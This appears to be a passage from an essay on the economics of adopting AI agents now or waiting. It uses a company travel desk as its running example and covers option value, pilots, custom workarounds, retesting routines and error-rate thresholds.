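The experiment can't show how often AI misleads people, because it included only one task that GPT-4 did badly, and the team chose it for that reason. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that such a task was hard to find even in 2023. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, so we can't infer from its mistakes what AI gets wrong now.

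Later studies address the question less directly. Gans cites a 2025 field study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant made customer-support staff more productive on average, though the effect varied widely between workers and types of problem. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers an online experiment by Haslberger and colleagues with a nearly representative sample of working-age people in the UK. The experiment's results suggest that AI's usefulness depends on a task's clarity as well as its complexity, since ambiguous tasks take more skill in prompting.

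*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment that varied whether an AI made its mistakes on easy or hard tasks. The paper proposes that people can learn a tool's limits from fewer examples when it fails where they expect it to. If so, people will find the limits of today's models hard to learn, because these models can prove a famous theorem and still miscount coffee mugs.

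All of this research predates the models of late 2026, so the travel desk has to measure how many errors its own clerks catch. It could do this by planting known errors among the agent's bookings. If the clerks' true catch rate is 90%, a test with 100 planted errors has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell 90% from 86%. A test with 400 planted errors reduces the margin to about three points.

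### What waiting is worth

Economists studied whether to wait for better technology long before modern AI. In 1976 Nathan Rosenberg argued that buyers' expectations of future improvements strongly influence whether they adopt a technology now. In *On technological expectations* (1983), he notes that behavior can look irrational to someone who assumes nothing will change, yet make sense given what people expect. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

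Such delays can be long. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking from 1949. No major American producer adopted it until 1964, and it accounted for 12.2% of the country's steel capacity in 1968 and 80% in 1980. One explanation Hoppe reviews is that firms waited until the technology was advanced enough.

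*Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) models a firm that can buy the best technology available or wait for a better one. The firm buys once its own technology has fallen far enough behind. Hoppe explains that news of a coming discovery can make the firm hold off. But if time passes without an advance, the firm expects less from waiting, so a technology it once turned down can become worth buying. For the travel desk, a plateau can therefore be a reason to stop waiting and use the agents that exist, despite their flaws.

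Waiting is especially valuable when a company can't undo its decision. *Option value an introductory guide* gives three conditions for this extra value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, more information will arrive over time, and the decision can wait.

Suppose the company could rebuild its whole booking process around AI for a nonrefundable $100,000. After the first year, the system would save either $180,000 or $60,000 in total, with equal probability, depending on how good next year's models are. Investing now has an expected profit of $20,000, plus any savings in the first year. If the company waits a year, it will invest only if the models turn out well, for an expected profit of $40,000 (half of $80,000). Waiting is therefore better unless the first year's savings exceed $20,000. The company can be much less cautious about adopting a supervised agent that the desk can cancel at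 any time.

Financial markets may already treat AI as an option of this kind. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI. After ChatGPT's release, these firms' share prices rose, but lenders charged them nearly 0.08 percentage points more interest per standard deviation of exposure. The researchers argue that ChatGPT gave the firms an option to reorganize their work. It's also possible that lenders simply expected AI to hurt some of them.

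### Learning before committing

The main argument against waiting is that a firm learns by using AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, a small pilot and waiting. In its model, the benefit of AI depends on the product of the AI's quality and the firm's ability to use it. Full deployment brings benefits immediately, but the installed system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot is cheap and earns nothing, but it makes the firm better at using AI later. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm doesn't learn from it.

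The table shows some of Tewari's results. AI's current level is 1, and full deployment costs 2 units. The last three columns give the expected profit from each choice in the same units.

| Expected future level of AI | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
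| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Full deployment is best when the system can take advantage of new models, for example because the company can replace the model without rebuilding everything around it. When the system can't, faster progress makes it much more attractive to run a pilot and delay full deployment.

Tewari chose these values as illustrations. They favor pilots because Tewari assumes that a firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment, while acknowledging that it may learn more from deployment. If the firm learned the same amount from each, the pilot's value in the first row would fall from 0.12 to −0.04, and waiting would be best. In the third row, it would fall from 0.73 to about 0.33, and the pilot would still be best. Tewari works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI and discloses that its investments could be affected.

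Supervised use of the agent is both a pilot and a deployment, because the travel desk learns where the agent fails while saving money from the first day. The savings alone make it a better choice than waiting.

The decision also depends on competitors. In some of the models that Hoppe surveys, the first firm to adopt takes business from its rivals, which encourages every firm to adopt sooner. In others, each firm waits for another to go first and reveal whether the technology works, and they may never adopt it. A travel desk that serves only its own company risks little by adopting second, but a travel agency might lose customers.

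### Custom workarounds

A company can also build software to make up for a weakness in today's models. Suppose the agent often misreads airline notices, and the company could pay $60,000 for a program that converts them into a format the agent can handle. If the program saves $5,000 a month, the company recovers its money in 12 months. The program is therefore worth building only if general models take more than a year to read the notices reliably without it.

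That year starts when the program is finished. If building it takes four months, general models have to remain worse than the program at the task until 16 months from today. If the program also costs $1,000 a month to maintain, it needs 15 months of use to pay for itself instead of 12.

According to *The AI Investment Paradox* (Sammartino, 2026), a company that builds a custom tool may find the same thing on sale as a standard feature before it has finished or soon afterward, but a company that waits may miss the opportunity. This is a commentator's observation rather than a measurement, but there are examples of both kinds. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months, so a workaround for that weakness would have had little time to recover its cost. By contrast, a law office that built a search system in mid-2025 because its contracts didn't fit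 into a context window would still need one today.

If the company can't tell which case applies, it can calculate the expected profit. Suppose general models are equally likely to catch up 6 months or 24 months after the company finishes the program. It would lose $30,000 in the first case and make $60,000 in the second, for an expected profit of $15,000. The company can choose better probabilities by considering what makes progress fast or slow. A weakness that developers can easily test for and many customers complain about is a poor target for a workaround.

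Workarounds can also make it harder to move to a better model. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests this as one possible reason users don't switch models more readily, along with the cost of experimenting and real differences between the models. The travel company should therefore keep the conversion program separate from the rest of its system, so it can turn the program off when a new model doesn't need it.

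### Preparations that keep their value

Some preparations remain useful whichever model the company uses. The most valuable is probably a set of test cases from the company's own work, such as the 200 past rebooking requests in the earlier forecast, because the company can use them to test directly whether a new model is good enough for that work.

Clean records help too. An agent can't follow a travel policy that exists only in a clerk's memory, however intelligent it is. Writing the policy down also helps new clerks, so the work is useful even if AI never becomes good enough.

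The company also needs clear criteria for success, like those in the earlier forecast. Without them, two clerks may mark the same booking differently, and the company can't calculate a failure rate.

Tewari recommends designing pilots around questions that will still matter after the model changes. These include who is responsible for the work, whether the company can legally and reliably use the data, which exceptions need human judgment, and whether employees behave differently once they have the tool. Instructions tailored to one model's quirks are much less likely to stay useful.

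This distinction affects the cost of a workaround. If $25,000 of the $60,000 pays for test cases and clean records that the company needs anyway, the program costs $35,000 and pays for itself in seven months.

### A routine for retesting

The travel desk should keep every request that the agent failed and record why. The reason often shows whether waiting will help.

| Why the agent failed | What to do |
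|---|---|
| It couldn't see the traveler's calendar | Give it access, since a better model would have the same problem |
| The travel policy was ambiguous | Rewrite the policy |
| It misread a picture of a boarding pass | Test the next model, since picture reading has improved quickly |
| It succeeded on some tries and failed on others | Keep checking its work, since consistency has improved slowly |
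| The answer key was wrong | Correct the key and recalculate the failure rate |

When a new model comes out, the desk should rerun the failed requests several times each, along with requests that the old model got right. Rerunning only the failures would make almost any model look better. For example, an agent that fails at random on 12% of tries will get about 88% of its failed requests right when they are rerun, without having improved. Including the earlier successes can also show whether the new model has become worse at something. The Princeton researchers similarly recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, because an agent's performance can decline without anyone noticing.

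The number of different requests matters more than the number of tries. If an agent handles 100 randomly chosen requests without a failure, the desk can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3%. But an agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 37% chance of passing that test. If the test instead uses 210 requests and allows up to two failures, a pass gives the desk the same confidence, and the same agent has a 65% chance of passing. Running each request five times helps reveal intermittent failures, but the results don't count as 1,050 separate requests, because failures tend to cluster on particular requests.

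Running 210 requests five times costs $2,100 at $2 a try. Marking the results by hand at $6 each would cost about three times as much, so a program that checks them automatically would soon pay for itself. The desk could also begin with 30 requests and stop if the agent fails several of them.

The company should set its adoption threshold before it sees the results. Otherwise, people who have spent months on the project may decide that 5% is close enough to 3%. The travel desk needs two thresholds: 3% for replacing clerks if the AI's work can't be checked, and about 1% for dropping the checks if it can. Tewari also recommends deciding in advance what result would end a pilot, because a pilot without such a rule can cost money indefinitely.

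### Betting on progress and giving up too soon

A company that relies on a forecast can lose a lot of money even if the forecast is correct. Suppose the travel desk handles 10,000 requests a year and replaces its clerks with the unsupervised agent today, expecting failures to halve every year. If they do, the desk will lose about $420,000 over the first two years, before the agent breaks even, and won't recover that money until the sixth year. If failures instead level off at 6%, it will lose $180,000 a year for as long as it keeps using the agent. Switching back may also be hard, because the clerks who knew the work will have left.

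A company also bets on progress when it rejects supervised use because a fully reliable agent seems two years away. It gives up about $53,000 in savings if the agent arrives on time and about $106,000 if the agent takes four years.

The opposite mistake is to test AI once, see it fail and never try again. Gans calls this an "abstention trap." In Gans's model, users learn how reliable the AI is only on the tasks they give it and on similar ones. If a new AI model is better at a task they have stopped giving to AI, they don't find out and don't benefit. Gans assumes that new AI models never get worse at anything, which isn't always true, so some caution about them is justified. But a company that tried computer-use agents when they completed 12% of OSWorld's tasks, and never tested them again, would have missed the rise to 66.3%.

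The cost of information can lead to the same mistake. Hoppe describes a model by McCardle in which a firm pays for information about a new technology. After enough bad news, the firm stops paying and permanently rejects the technology, even if adopting it would have been profitable. A cheap retest makes this less likely.

For some tasks, it is reasonable to give up on using AI for several years. If a failure cost $600,000 instead of $600, the break-even failure rate would be 0.003%, and the desk would need to see about 100,000 requests without a failure to be confident that an agent's rate was that low. No likely improvement in the next model would settle whether to adopt it, so the company would do better to look for ways to reduce the loss from each failure.

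Retesting is easy to justify for the ordinary rebooking task. An unsupervised agent with a 1% failure rate would cost $8 per request and save $120,000 a year compared with clerks. If a retest costs $5,000, it would be worth running even if the new model had only a 5% chance of having reached that failure rate, because the expected savings in the first year would be $6,000.
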